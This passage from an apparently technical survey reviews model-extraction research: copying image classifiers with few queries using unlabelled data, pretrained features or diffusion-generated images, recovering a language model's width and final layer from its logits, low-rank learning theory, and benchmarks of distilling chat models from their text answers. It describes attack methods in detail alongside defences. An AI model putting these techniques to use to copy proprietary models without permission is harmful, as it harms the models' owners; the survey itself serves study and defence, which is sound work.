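*CEGA* (2025) compares selection methods for graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network, such as products linked by being bought together. Its budgets run from 2C to 20C queries, where C is the number of classes, so a target with ten classes receives 20 to 200 queries. CEGA had higher fidelity and accuracy than the other active-learning methods on six datasets. Its lead grew as the budget rose from 2C to between 10C and 15C, most clearly on two of the datasets. This fits the idea that selection works better once the substitute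 has learned something, but the comparison is with other selection methods rather than random queries.

More queries don't always produce a better copy. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) finds that some copies of language models get worse as the query budget grows from 100 to 10,000.

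## Unlabelled data and pretrained models in place of queries

Pal and colleagues gained about three percentage points of fidelity by choosing queries with a score instead of at random. Unlabelled data and pretrained models, which require no queries, can make a much larger difference. A collection of unlabelled images shows the learner which inputs resemble one another. A public pretrained model supplies features, which are properties of an image, such as textures and shapes, that a classifier can use to make its decision.

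Suppose the inputs fall into ten separate clusters, and the target gives all the inputs in a cluster the same one of ten labels. A learner with enough unlabelled inputs to see the clusters can query one input from each and apply the answer to the rest of that cluster. Ten queries then give a perfect copy on inputs of this kind, however large the clusters are. The counting bound is also ten, because there are 10¹⁰ ways to label the clusters and each answer has ten possible values. A learner that can't see the clusters and queries at random needs about 29 queries on average to hit each cluster once, and it still has to find out where the clusters end.

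The saving depends on the target giving the same label to inputs in the same cluster. If 5% of the inputs have a different label from the rest of their cluster, the ten-query copy is wrong on about that many, and finding the exceptions takes more queries. If the clusters are kinds of animal but the target sorts photographs into indoor and outdoor, every cluster may contain both labels. Unlabelled data therefore gives the learner a reason to guess that the target belongs to a much smaller hypothesis class, but it doesn't reduce the worst-case number of queries for the original large class.

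### Semi-supervised extraction

Training on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones is called semi-supervised learning. In 2019 Jagielski and colleagues tried using it to copy two image classifiers, one trained on CIFAR-10 and the other on SVHN, a collection of digits from photographs of house numbers. They used a method called MixMatch, in which the copy predicts labels for the images that haven't been queried and trains on those predictions as well as on the target's labels. It also trains on altered versions of the images, which encourages it to label similar images the same way, so a few labels can spread through a cluster of them.

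For comparison, they trained other copies only on the images they had queried. The table gives task accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Queries | Queried images only | With unlabelled images | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 53.35 | 87.98 | 95.75 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 73.47 | 90.63 | 95.75 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 86.51 | 93.29 | 95.75 |
| SVHN | 250 | 79.25 | 95.82 | 97.36 |
| SVHN | 1,000 | 89.47 | 96.87 | 97.36 |
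| SVHN | 4,000 | 94.25 | 97.07 | 97.36 |

On both tasks, 250 queries with unlabelled images gave a more accurate copy than 4,000 queries without them. On CIFAR-10, raising the number of queries from 250 to 4,000 added about five points of accuracy with unlabelled images and 33 without them. Fidelity followed the same pattern and was less than one point above accuracy in every case.

The unlabelled images were the target's own training set with the labels removed, 50,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 73,257 for SVHN. Jagielski and colleagues think it natural to assume that a thief has unlabelled data, since a thief presumably has images to classify and wants to avoid paying for each one. But a thief would rarely have the target's training images, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the 35-point gain would remain with images from a different source.

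### Features from a pretrained model

Raj and Varma (2025), in *Examining the Threat Landscape*, copied image classifiers with vision transformers, a kind of neural network, that had already been trained on 14 million ImageNet photographs. When they plotted the features these networks compute for CIFAR-10 images, the ten classes already formed well-separated clusters, much as in the ten-cluster example, even though the networks hadn't been trained on CIFAR-10. Raj and Varma could therefore leave the features alone and train only the final layer, which has about 10,000 of the 303 million parameters in the largest transformer.

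*Attackers Can Do Better* shows how this affects the number of queries. The target was a CIFAR-10 classifier with 93.61% accuracy that returned only hard labels. One substitute, SimpleNet, started from random weights, and the other, ResNet-18, started from weights trained on ImageNet. For both, the queries were images from the target's training set.

| Queries | SimpleNet from scratch, accuracy (%) | Pretrained ResNet-18, accuracy (%) |
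|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50.41 | 82.31 |
| 5,000 | 72.28 | 89.11 |
| 10,000 | 79.55 | 92.01 |
| 20,000 | 85.15 | 93.35 |
| 45,000 | 90.45 | 95.29 |

SimpleNet needed between 10,000 and 20,000 queries to match what the pretrained network reached with 1,000. Some of this difference may come from the architectures, since SimpleNet also did worse than ResNet when used as the target. The pretrained network's lead shrank from 32 points to five as the number of queries grew, which suggests that the additional labels gradually made up for SimpleNet's lack of pretraining.

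With 45,000 queries, the pretrained copy was more accurate than its target, which is good for theft but not for reconnaissance. A larger pretrained network, ResNet-34, was 96.67% accurate when copying the same target. It reproduced 98.44% of the target's correct answers but only 21.13% of its mistakes. Raj and Varma's results show the difference even more clearly. With 5,000 queries, their copy of a weak CIFAR-10 classifier was 82.97% accurate and the target was 80.74% accurate, but the two agreed on only 73.20% of the test images.

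Raj and Varma's copy agreed far more often with a target built on the same large transformer, 94.28% of the time. They conclude that building a classifier on a powerful public model makes it easier to copy. However, that target was also much more accurate, at 97.61%, and *Attackers Can Do Better* reports that copies imitate accurate targets more closely because correct answers are easier to learn than mistakes.

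In another experiment, Raj and Varma retrained all the layers of each target, which raised the accuracy of ResNet-34, an older kind of network, to 97.41%. Its copy agreed with it on 93.96% of the images, compared with 91.06% for a medium-sized transformer. On CIFAR-10, the target's accuracy therefore seems to matter more than the kind of network it was built on. On a harder task, recognizing 67 kinds of indoor scene, the transformer was still easier to copy (53.96% agreement, compared with 41.42% for ResNet-34).

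### Where the images come from

An attacker who starts from a pretrained network still needs suitable images to send as queries. *Attackers Can Do Better* also compares three sources of images, using the same number of queries for each, with the pretrained ResNet-18 and the same target as in the table above. CINIC-10 contains other photographs from the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. The generated images came from Stable Diffusion, a public program that makes images from text. The table below gives fidelity on real CIFAR-10 test images.

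| Source of the queries | Fidelity with 1,000 queries (%) | Fidelity with 45,000 queries (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The target's training data | 82.50 | 93.40 |
| CINIC-10 | 71.49 | 89.64 |
| Generated images | 66.32 | 77.28 |

A thousand of the target's own training images produced a better copy than 45,000 generated ones, and the same was true for the two other targets in the study. A copier who has only generated images might overestimate how well the copy matches the target. The copy made with 45,000 queries agreed with the target on 92.94% of the generated images held back for checking, almost 16 points more than on real photographs.

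Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *Beyond Labeling Oracles* that access to the right data explains most of the success of model extraction. They gave the learner a random share of the target's training data without labels. The learner queried the target on all of it, received the full list of class probabilities for each example, and trained a copy. One target classified CIFAR-10 images. The other was a BERT language model trained on MNLI, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

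| Training data the learner held | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | MNLI accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79.21 | 77.85 |
| 50% | 92.09 | 81.94 |
| Target's own accuracy | 95.54 | 83.64 |

Shafran and colleagues trained their copy on 5,000 labelled images, ten per cent of the CIFAR-10 training set. It was almost nine percentage points less accurate than the copy that Jagielski and colleagues made with 250 queries. Jagielski and colleagues had labels for only those 250 images, but they trained their copy on all 50,000. The two groups also used different networks and training methods.

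The researchers then let the learner add queries from other sources until the total equalled the size of the target's training set. For CIFAR-10 these were random pixels, house numbers from SVHN, or photographs from CIFAR-100, a related collection with a hundred classes. For the language task they were random letters, random words, or sentences from Wikipedia. Such queries improved the result by up to 50% for a learner that held 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, but by at most 1.4% for one that held half of them.

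### A target with useless answers off the task

Queries from another source can help only if the target's answers to them reveal something about its behaviour on the task. Shafran and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier whose boundary is a straight line through the origin. The customers' inputs all lie in the middle section, but a query far outside it still helps to determine the slope, because the same line continues there. The owner can bend the boundary outside the middle section without customers noticing. If the owner bends it in a different direction on each side, a learner that doesn't know which section matters has to estimate five numbers instead of one. With two bends on each side, it has to estimate nine.

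To test this on real classifiers, the researchers altered the targets to give misleading answers to unfamiliar inputs. If the original classifier is confident enough, the altered target returns the original answer. Otherwise it finds the training examples that the input most resembles and returns plausible-looking probabilities for a class other than theirs. Similar inputs usually get the same false class, so a copy can waste some of its capacity learning the false pattern.

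Confidence was a poor way to recognize unfamiliar images. The original CIFAR-10 classifier gave 59% of random-noise images a confidence above 90%. Shafran and colleagues therefore halved the logits before calculating the probabilities. For the earlier logits of 2, 1 and 0, this reduces the top probability from 0.67 to 0.51. With halved logits, only 0.00001% of the noise images passed the 90% threshold.

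Against the altered targets, the copies' accuracy fell to about the level they reached without any extra queries, and sometimes below it. On the language task, accuracy fell less when the extra queries were random words or Wikipedia sentences. These queries share many common words with the real inputs, so the target was often confident about them and returned its original answers.

The alteration also affected honest customers, because the target wasn't always confident about real CIFAR-10 images. At a threshold of 90%, it gave false answers to 15.9% of these images, and its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 84.1%. At 95%, its accuracy was 60.4%. Some of the damage to the copies may therefore have come from false answers to images that belonged to the task. Shafran and colleagues present the alteration as a way to measure how much extraction relies on these extra answers, and say a usable defence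 would take more work.

### Is the target just a labelling service?

The researchers also trained copies on the same data with three kinds of label: the target's probabilities, its hard labels, and the correct labels from the original dataset. The copies were almost equally accurate. With 30% of the training data, they also learned at about the same speed. Shafran and colleagues conclude that a learner with enough suitable data gets only labels from the target, and could buy those from human annotators instead.

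They estimate that labelling all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images would cost $2,000 through Google or $2,400 through Amazon. DFME, which trains an image generator from scratch, used 20 million queries in their experiments, so it would be cheaper than Amazon's labels only if the target charged less than $0.00012 per answer. For a learner that queries 3,000 images, the break-even price is $0.80 per answer. But this compares 3,000 answers with labels for the whole dataset, and their CIFAR-10 copy was still 16 points behind the target after 5,000 queries.

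Using the target model to label data may be very cheap. In this estimate, Amazon's price for human labelling is $0.04 per image, while its price for an online prediction in 2019 was $0.0001, so one human label costs as much as 400 predictions. The ratio could be much smaller for a commercial image classifier because prices differ between services, but the argument that copiers could simply hire annotators depends on this ratio.

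The comparison of labels also has a problem, because the learner queried images on which the target had been trained. A well-trained network usually gives nearly all of its training images the correct label with high confidence. The three kinds of label were then almost the same, so it isn't surprising that they produced similar copies. New images from the same source would have been a stronger test.

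Jagielski and colleagues found a case where the target's answers were better than the correct labels for training a copy. Their target had been trained on a billion Instagram photographs. The learner had about 130,000 ImageNet photographs and trained one copy on the correct labels and another on the target's probabilities. They also tried adding a second task, in which the copy sees each unlabelled ImageNet photograph in four orientations and predicts how far it has been rotated. The table shows how often the copy's top five guesses, out of a thousand classes, included the correct one.

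| Labels used for training | Without the rotation task (%) | With the rotation task (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 83.50 | 85.10 |
| Target's answers | 84.81 | 86.17 |

The target's answers added 1.3 points without the rotation task and 1.1 points with it. These gains are small, but annotators who gave only the correct class couldn't have produced them. They probably reflect what the target had learned from its much larger collection, such as which classes look alike.

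Some labels are also expensive or impossible to buy. Shafran and colleagues acknowledge that labelling medical data may cost far more than labelling everyday photographs. A hospital scan might need a specialist's opinion, and the patient data needed for training may be hard to get. When suitable data is scarce, the target can also provide useful outputs for images that no annotator could label correctly. For example, a photograph of a house number fits none of CIFAR-10's classes, which are all animals or vehicles, but the target's output for it can still help train a model when only 500 suitable images are available.

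Other tasks have no correct answer apart from the target's. If a company's model sorts customers into its own marketing categories, an outside annotator can't look up the true category. Annotators' labels are also insufficient whenever the learner wants fidelity, because correct labels don't reveal where the target makes mistakes. Shafran and colleagues measured only accuracy, so their result applies to a thief who wants a working classifier for a task that annotators understand.

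### When probabilities help more than hard labels

Shafran and colleagues found little benefit from probabilities when the learner had plenty of the target's training data. This seems to conflict with six earlier papers that compared the two kinds of answer. All six, listed in *Attackers Can Do Better*, found that probabilities produced better copies, but five of them used artificial images or photographs unrelated to the target's task.

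The figures from Shafran and colleagues show that the source of the queries matters. In each case, the learner had some of the CIFAR-10 training images and used other images for the rest of its query budget.

| Training images held | Additional queries | Accuracy with hard labels (%) | Accuracy with probabilities (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | random pixels | 26.43 | 47.24 |
| 1% | SVHN house numbers | 68.14 | 75.33 |
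| 10% | random pixels | 81.31 | 82.56 |

One likely reason is that the target's predictions are less certain for unfamiliar images. Suppose the classifier for cats, dogs and foxes receives a picture of a wolf and returns probabilities of 0.05, 0.50 and 0.45. The hard label is "dog", which doesn't show that the picture is close to the boundary between dogs and foxes. For an ordinary photograph of a dog, the probabilities might be 0.001, 0.998 and 0.001, which add little information to the label.

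### Queries drawn from a diffusion model

A learner without suitable photographs can now generate them with a diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion. These models are trained on enormous collections of existing images. They start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture matching a text description appears. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the Vulnerability of Black Box Models via Diffusion Models*, used Stable Diffusion to copy image classifiers without any real photographs of their own.

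For each task, they generated 200,000 pictures from descriptions that named the classes, such as "a photo of a church". They first trained the substitute on these pictures without querying the target. They then selected an equal number of pictures from each class, queried the target once on each, and trained the substitute further on the target's hard labels. With 5,000 queries, the copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier was 81.58% accurate (81.51% in the paper's table), compared with 93.92% for the target. With the same number of queries, the best of five earlier methods that train their own generators reached 12.57%, where guessing would give 10%.

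Most of that 81.58% did not come from the queries. Before the first query, the substitute was already 80.6% accurate.

| Training on generated pictures beforehand | Queries | Answers | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0 | none | 80.6 |
| No | 5,000 | hard labels | 47.9 |
| Yes | 5,000 | hard labels | 81.58 |
| Yes | 200,000 | hard labels | 87.86 |
| Yes | 5,000 | probabilities | 88.8 |

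The 5,000 hard labels added about one point. Elsewhere the paper gives 87% for 5,000 queries, which doesn't match its table. The substitute had learned what aeroplanes and cats look like from the generator, which had learned it from photographs that people had collected and described. The comparison with earlier methods therefore mostly shows the benefit of a pretrained generator, since those methods had to use queries to learn to make images. Probabilities raised accuracy eight points above the zero-query figure, which fits the pattern that they help most when the queries differ from the target's training data.

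The target contributed more on CIFAR-100. The substitute was 45.5% accurate before any queries and 60.51% after 150,000, so the target's answers added 15 points. On one set of ten ImageNet classes, the substitute reached 73.64% with 30 queries, or three per class. The ten-cluster example shows that this few labels could be enough if the substitute had already separated the classes. But it might also have learned the classes' names from the descriptions, in which case the labels added almost nothing. Only its accuracy before the queries would show which explanation is right.

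The method also needs descriptive class names and a generator trained on data similar to the target's. If a model sorts loan applications into "grade A" and "grade B", the learner can't write a useful description from those names. A factory's photographs of its own defective parts may look unlike anything in the generator's training data. For such targets, the learner has to get much more of its information from queries.

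Researchers often call extraction of this kind "data-free". The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) applies the term to methods in which the attacker has no prior access to the target's training data. *DiMEx* (2026) defines it more strictly, also ruling out any other images from the same source. The *DiMEx* method uses a pretrained diffusion model to avoid wasting early queries on noise, with a query budget typically below 100,000. Under either definition, an attack can count as data-free even if its generator has learned from a huge collection of photographs that includes every class the target recognizes.

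## Language models queried for text or token probabilities

A language model returns text, whereas an image classifier returns a label or a short list of numbers. The model generates the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Some services return only the finished text, while others also return the probabilities or the logits from which they are computed.

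One text answer can carry far more information than a label. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most 16.6 bits, so an answer of 500 tokens carries at most about 8,300 bits. Real text carries much less, because most of its tokens are easy to predict.

The set of possible targets is also enormous. A network with 8 billion 16-bit weights takes 128 billion bits to specify. If every setting of the weights computed a different function, the counting bound would be about 15 million answers of 500 tokens each. Training doesn't produce arbitrary settings, so this figure is a poor guide to real models, but nobody has identified a small hypothesis class known to contain those models. Learning theorists have instead looked for regularities in the text a model produces, whatever its architecture.

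When a model samples its answers at random, a learner that sees only text needs extra queries to estimate token probabilities. If a model continues a certain prompt with "rain" 30% of the time, the learner needs about 8,100 answers to estimate this probability to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. If the service returns probabilities, one query is enough. A token with a probability of one in a million probably won't appear in those 8,100 answers.

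The copy has to reproduce this randomness, unlike the flipped labels discussed earlier. Theorists therefore compare the two models using total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the models give to any set of texts. If one model writes "rain" 30% of the time and "sun" otherwise, and the other writes "rain" 40% of the time and "sun" otherwise, the distance is 0.1. Differences can add up over a text. If the next-token distributions are always within 0.001 of each other, the distance for texts of 100 tokens is at most 0.1.

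A small distance doesn't guarantee good answers to every prompt. If one in a million of the target's own texts begins with a certain prompt, a copy could continue that prompt with nonsense and add at most one in a million to the distance. Customers choose their own prompts, so a copy can do well by this measure and still have low fidelity on those prompts.

### A table of prompts and continuations

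The simplest regularity is easiest to see in a table whose rows are prompts and whose columns are possible continuations. Each entry is the probability that the model follows that prompt with that continuation.

| Prompt | sunny | rainy | snowy |
|---|---|---|---|
| In July it was | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| In January it was | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| In April it was | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The April row is the average of the other two. The rank of a table is the smallest number of rows whose weighted sums can produce all the others, so this table has rank 2. Given the first two rows and the rank, a learner can work out the whole April row from one entry, however many columns the table has. The 0.5 for "sunny" is halfway between 0.8 and 0.2, so each weight must be one half, and those weights give the other entries.

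The complete tables are too large to write down. For texts of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 1,000, the table for a split in the middle has 10³⁰ rows and 10³⁰ columns. A language model has rank S if the table for every split point has rank at most S.

Hidden Markov models, which researchers used for language long before neural networks, have low rank. At each step, such a model is in one of S hidden states, writes a token that depends on the state, and moves at random to another state. A prompt affects the continuation only by changing how likely each state is, so every row is a weighted average of S rows, one for each state. In the example, the two states could be summer and winter weather.

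### Learning from sampled continuations

Low rank alone doesn't make a model easy to learn from random texts. Suppose a model writes 100 random bits followed by one more, which is 1 if an odd number of the bits in a secret set of positions are 1. The model flips this last bit 10% of the time. Hidden Markov models can produce texts like these, and researchers believe no efficient algorithm can find the secret positions from random examples.

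The problem is easy when the learner can choose the prompts. The learner writes 99 zeros and a single 1, and the next bit shows whether the position of that 1 is in the secret set, unless the model flips the bit. By repeating each of the 100 possible prompts 24 times and taking the majority answer for each, the learner finds the whole set with at least 95% confidence in 2,400 queries.

Liu and Moitra (2024), in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, call this kind of question a conditional query. The learner supplies the beginning of a text and receives a random continuation. Mahajan, Kakade and colleagues introduced the idea in 2023, with an algorithm that learns low-rank models if they also meet a further condition, which many don't. (They called the condition "fidelity", but it has nothing to do with how closely a copy imitates its target.)

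Liu and Moitra removed the condition. For a target of rank S that generates texts of T tokens from a vocabulary of size O, their algorithm produces a copy within total variation distance η of the target, with probability at least 1 − η. The number of queries and the computing time are both polynomial in S, O, T and 1/η. The theorem doesn't specify the exponents, so it doesn't give a query count for a particular model.

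The algorithm stores a small set of basis prompts for each position in the text. It also estimates how to write each basis prompt, extended by one token, as a weighted sum of the basis prompts for the next position. To generate text, the copy uses the current weights to calculate the next token's probabilities, draws a token and updates the weights, without querying the target again.

The choice of basis prompts matters because the learner only has estimates of their rows. July and January are good choices in the weather example. Suppose the learner instead used April and May, and the May row was 0.53, 0.29 and 0.18. The July row would be ten times the May row minus nine times the April row, so an error of 0.01 in a May entry would become an error of 0.1. The algorithm therefore looks for basis prompts that express the others with small weights.

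Errors can still grow from one token to the next. If each update made the error 10% larger, it would be almost 14,000 times larger after 100 tokens. Liu and Moitra prevent this growth by correcting the weights after each token. The copy solves an optimization problem to find the closest distribution, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, that it can express with small weights. This makes generating text slower.

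### What the final layer reveals

A service that returns logits exposes another low-rank table. In nearly all modern language models, the earlier layers turn the prompt into a list of d numbers, where d is the model's width. The final layer multiplies this list by a matrix with one row per token to produce the logits. The width is much smaller than the vocabulary, perhaps 4,096 compared with 100,000 tokens.

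If the width were 2, every logit after a given prompt would be a weighted sum of the same two numbers. Every set of logits the model could produce would then usually be a weighted sum of the sets it produced after two different prompts. In general, if the width is d, a table of complete logits has a rank of at most d, however many prompts it contains. A few thousand complete answers could therefore be enough to measure the width from the table's rank.

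The same table reveals the final matrix, but only up to a change of coordinates. The logits stay the same if the matrix is multiplied by any invertible d-by-d matrix and the inverse is applied to the list of numbers that enters the final layer. Rescaling a neuron in a smaller network creates the same kind of ambiguity.

In 2024 Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used such an attack to recover the width and final matrix of commercial production language models, according to *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025).

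An attacker who recovers only the final layer doesn't have a working copy of the model. The final layer determines which combinations of logits are possible, but the earlier layers determine which combination the model produces for a given prompt. In a model with 7 billion weights, a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000, the final layer would contain about 410 million weights, or 6% of the total.

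### Low rank in the logits of longer texts

Liu and Moitra's theorem doesn't apply to modern language models, because their probability tables don't have low rank. Two prompts on different subjects usually share almost no likely continuations, so their rows have large entries in different columns, and no row is close to a weighted sum of other rows.

Taking logarithms can lower the rank of a table of continuation probabilities. For example, a model that reads 20 bits and copies each one correctly with probability 0.99 has a table with a row for each of the 1,048,576 possible prompts. No row is a weighted sum of the others, so the table has rank 1,048,576. But the logarithm of a continuation's probability is a sum of 20 terms, one for each bit, so the table of logarithms has rank 21.

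Golowich and colleagues study a table of logits in which each row is a prompt and each column is a continuation paired with one possible next token. The entry is that token's logit after the prompt and the continuation, minus the average logit of all tokens at that point. When the continuation is empty, this is the table that reveals the final layer. Low rank in that case doesn't imply low rank for longer continuations, so they had to measure the rank for those separately.

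The researchers used open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and up to 10,000 prompts and 10,000 continuations. For each continuation, they kept only the 50 most likely next tokens. They then measured how much each additional unit of rank contributed to the table (its singular value). For OLMo-7b, the i-th singular value fell roughly as 1/i^0.536.

The exponent matters because the complete table is exponentially large. If the exponent is above 0.5, a fixed rank is enough for any given relative error, however large the table becomes, but below 0.5 the rank needed for a small error grows in proportion to the table. Most of the measured exponents were only slightly above 0.5. They hardly changed when the researchers used smaller parts of the table, which is some evidence that the pattern continues in larger ones. An untrained 1-billion-parameter model had an exponent of about 0.374, so the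 low-rank structure seems to come from training.

They also tested whether the relationships between rows could predict text. For each of 50 prompts, they found weights that expressed its row in terms of other prompts' rows, then used those prompts' logits to generate five 15-token continuations. The resulting probabilities were closer to the model's own than those of an earlier version saved during training. Weights calculated from the next token alone worked well for the first token but much worse for later ones. The longer table therefore contains information that the final layer doesn't. Finding the weights required querying the model on the prompt itself, so this is not yet a way to copy the model.

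Golowich and colleagues prove that a polynomial number of queries is enough to closely copy a target model whose logit table has rank exactly d, provided each query returns the logits of every token in the vocabulary. In December 2025, the same researchers extended the theorem to approximately low-rank tables in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*.

| Source | Assumption about the target | What a query returns | Queries for a close copy |
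|---|---|---|---|
| Mahajan and colleagues, 2023 | low rank in probabilities and a further condition | random continuation | polynomial |
| Liu and Moitra | low rank in probabilities | random continuation | polynomial |
| Golowich and colleagues, October 2025 | exactly low rank in logits | all next-token logits | polynomial |
| Golowich and colleagues, December 2025 | approximately low rank in logits, with a very small average error | all next-token logits | polynomial |

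The December algorithm finds errors in its copy by testing it on random continuations, much as a learner can use random tests to imitate equivalence queries. For each position, it keeps a list of continuations on which the copy must match the target's logits. It then tests the copy on new continuations drawn from the target. If the logits differ too much on one of them, it adds that continuation to the list and starts again. With rank d, each added continuation must reveal a direction that the list didn't cover, which can happen only about d times per position, ignoring logarithmic factors.

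Approximate structure is harder to use with chosen queries than with random examples, because the learner might query texts on which the approximation fails badly. The algorithm avoids this by building every query from pieces of texts that the target model produces, plus at most two arbitrary tokens. The logits therefore need to be close to a low-rank table only on average over such texts.

Even so, real models don't come close to meeting the theorem's requirement that the average error of the best rank-d table fall as 1/d^C for some sufficiently large constant C. Golowich and colleagues measured this error for a 1-billion-parameter model at ranks from 5 to 500 and found that it fell as about 1/d^0.1. At that rate, halving the error takes about a thousandfold increase in rank. Raising the rank from 1 to 500 would leave a little over half the error, compared with 1/500 of it if C were 1.

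They ran a simplified version of their algorithm on TinyStories-8M, a very small model that writes children's stories. A copy of rank 4,000 produced readable but clumsy sentences, such as "there was a big house, where a family lived in the house". This shows that the method can capture some of a real model's behaviour, but a few sample sentences don't measure how close the copy was.

### Copies trained on text alone

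Many services return neither logits nor probabilities, so someone copying a model through one usually trains a smaller language model on its answers. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, a 2026 benchmark, compares six ways of doing this. The target was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model, and every copy started from the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Four fifths of the prompts in the shared pool came from real conversations with chatbots, and the rest came mostly from public sets of test questions.

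The simplest method, SeqKD, trains the copy directly on the target's answers. SODA starts the same way, then teaches the copy to prefer the target's answers to its own. Model Leeching keeps only the final answer from each response, and QEDKS generates most of its questions from templates and from the target's earlier answers. Like SODA, the other two methods, LoRD and GAD, compare the target's answers with the copy's during training.

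The researchers measured each copy's average accuracy on six sets of test questions. They also scored how similar its answers to 3,000 open-ended prompts were to the target's. The score equals 1 for identical texts and can fall below zero. They call it fidelity, although it does not measure how often the models agree. They tested four of the methods with three budgets.

| Method | Accuracy (%), 100 queries | 1,000 | 10,000 | Similarity, 100 queries | 1,000 | 10,000 |
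|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 60.70 | 61.10 | 60.54 | 0.343 | 0.337 | 0.139 |
| SODA | 60.86 | 61.12 | 61.44 | 0.344 | 0.338 | 0.159 |
| Model Leeching | 61.68 | 61.05 | 56.30 | 0.337 | 0.073 | −0.009 |
| QEDKS | 59.88 | 59.10 | 57.69 | 0.350 | 0.349 | 0.350 |

Using a hundred times as many queries raised accuracy by 0.6 points for SODA and lowered it for the other three methods. Similarity fell sharply for every method except QEDKS. By contrast, accuracy for the earlier image classifiers often rose by tens of points over a similar range of budgets.

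Accuracy most likely stayed flat because the copies could already answer the questions. The benchmark doesn't report the smaller Llama model's scores before it was trained on the target's answers, so how much those answers helped is unknown. They may have added almost nothing, as with the CIFAR-10 copy that was 80.6% accurate before its first query.

The falling similarity is harder to explain. With 10,000 queries, 46% of the four-token sequences in SeqKD's answers repeated earlier ones in the same answer, up from 12% with 100 queries. The additional answers came from the same target and the same pool of prompts, so the problem evidently arose in training. The researchers didn't adjust the main training settings for each budget, and settings that suit 100 examples may not suit 10,000. More queries can therefore produce a worse copy under a fixed training procedure, but they might still help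 if the training were tuned.

With 1,000 queries, Model Leeching's accuracy was within 0.1 points of the best, but its similarity was by far the lowest. Its copy had learned from bare answers, so it didn't write like the target. Average accuracy can hide large differences between subjects. GAD had the best score of the six methods on school mathematics problems (86.05%) and the worst on a broad test of academic knowledge (35.10%).

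The rankings may not hold for other models. The researchers also tested a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model as the target, with a 7-billion-parameter one as the starting point. With 1,000 queries, QEDKS was 5.7 points more accurate than SeqKD, but it had been two points less accurate with the Llama models. Chance may also have affected the results, because each figure comes from a single run. The paper gives SeqKD's accuracy with 1,000 queries as 61.10% in one comparison and 58.29% in another that used the same Llama models, a difference larger than most of the changes between budgets.

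A query count also doesn't show how much training text the learner receives, which can differ greatly between attacks with the same query budget. The target could write up to 1,536 tokens per answer, so 1,000 queries could return up to about 1.5 million tokens.

### Distillation by competing developers

Distillation means training one model on another's answers, and developers often use it to make smaller versions of their own models. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by Anthropic about large-scale campaigns to distil its Claude models without permission. The campaigns concentrated on a few valuable skills, including reasoning, tool use and coding.

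Copying only a few of a model's skills takes fewer queries. A copy that has to follow any instruction needs examples from many subjects, and Diao and colleagues note that this typically takes many more queries than copying one skill. Someone copying a few skills wants high accuracy or fidelity, in the sense used for classifiers, on a narrow distribution of inputs and accepts a poor copy elsewhere.

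Diao and colleagues also bound the gap between the copy's average loss on the answers it was trained on and its average loss on new ones. For many kinds of model, this gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, where n is the number of independent answers. Increasing n from 10,000 to a million therefore makes the bound ten times smaller. Duplicate answers don't count towards n because they contain no new information.

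A small gap only means the copy does about as well on new answers as on the ones it has seen, so a small network may imitate a much larger one equally badly on both. The bound also concerns the loss used in training, not accuracy or similarity, so it doesn't contradict the benchmark, where both fell as the number of answers grew.

A company can count the queries it receives in a distillation campaign, but even an exact count wouldn't show how much the answers contributed to the copy. A rival developer already has a pretrained model and its own training data, and may combine the collected answers with both. Measuring that contribution would require comparing the rival's model with a version trained without the answers, which the company can't do.

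## Whether the bounds predict the accuracy of substitute models

A query bound gives the number of queries a learner needs to reach a given error. Read the other way, the same formula gives the error that should remain after a given number of queries. This works well for linear classifiers, where the ellipsoid algorithm's query counts on the digit classifier came within 11% of the covering bound. Explaining the accuracy of a neural network trained on a target's answers in the same way takes five premises:

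1. The target belongs to a hypothesis class that the learner knows.
2. The error in the bound is the error that experimenters measure.
3. The hardest target in the class resembles the models that companies train.
4. Training finds whatever the answers determine.
5. The learner knows nothing about the target beyond its class.

The digit experiment came close to meeting all five. The learner knew the target was linear and started with no other information. No direction of the weight vector is much harder to find than any other, the algorithm kept track of the directions that fitted the answers, and the experimenters measured the same geometric error that the bound limits.

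### A class large enough to contain the target

If a copier guesses the target's architecture correctly, the copier's class of models contains the target. A wrong guess may not matter much if the substitute is large. *Active Learning with Neural Networks* (Zhu and Nowak, 2022) builds on the fact that a large enough network of rectified linear units can come as close as desired to any continuous function. In experiments, Orekondy and colleagues made a good copy with an architecture different from the target's, which also suggests that the class needn't be exactly right.

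But a larger class makes the bound weaker. Suppose the learner queries n random inputs and trains a copy on the answers. The copy will usually make more errors on new inputs from the same source than on the ones it was trained on. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, start from the classical limit on this gap for a finite class F:

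gap ≤ √((ln |F| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

with probability at least 1 − δ. A network with a million 32-bit weights has 2^32,000,000 possible settings, so ln |F| is about 22 million. With 4,000 answers and δ = 0.05, the gap is at most 53. No error rate can exceed 1, so this bound is vacuous, meaning that it rules nothing out. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 would take 1.1 billion answers.

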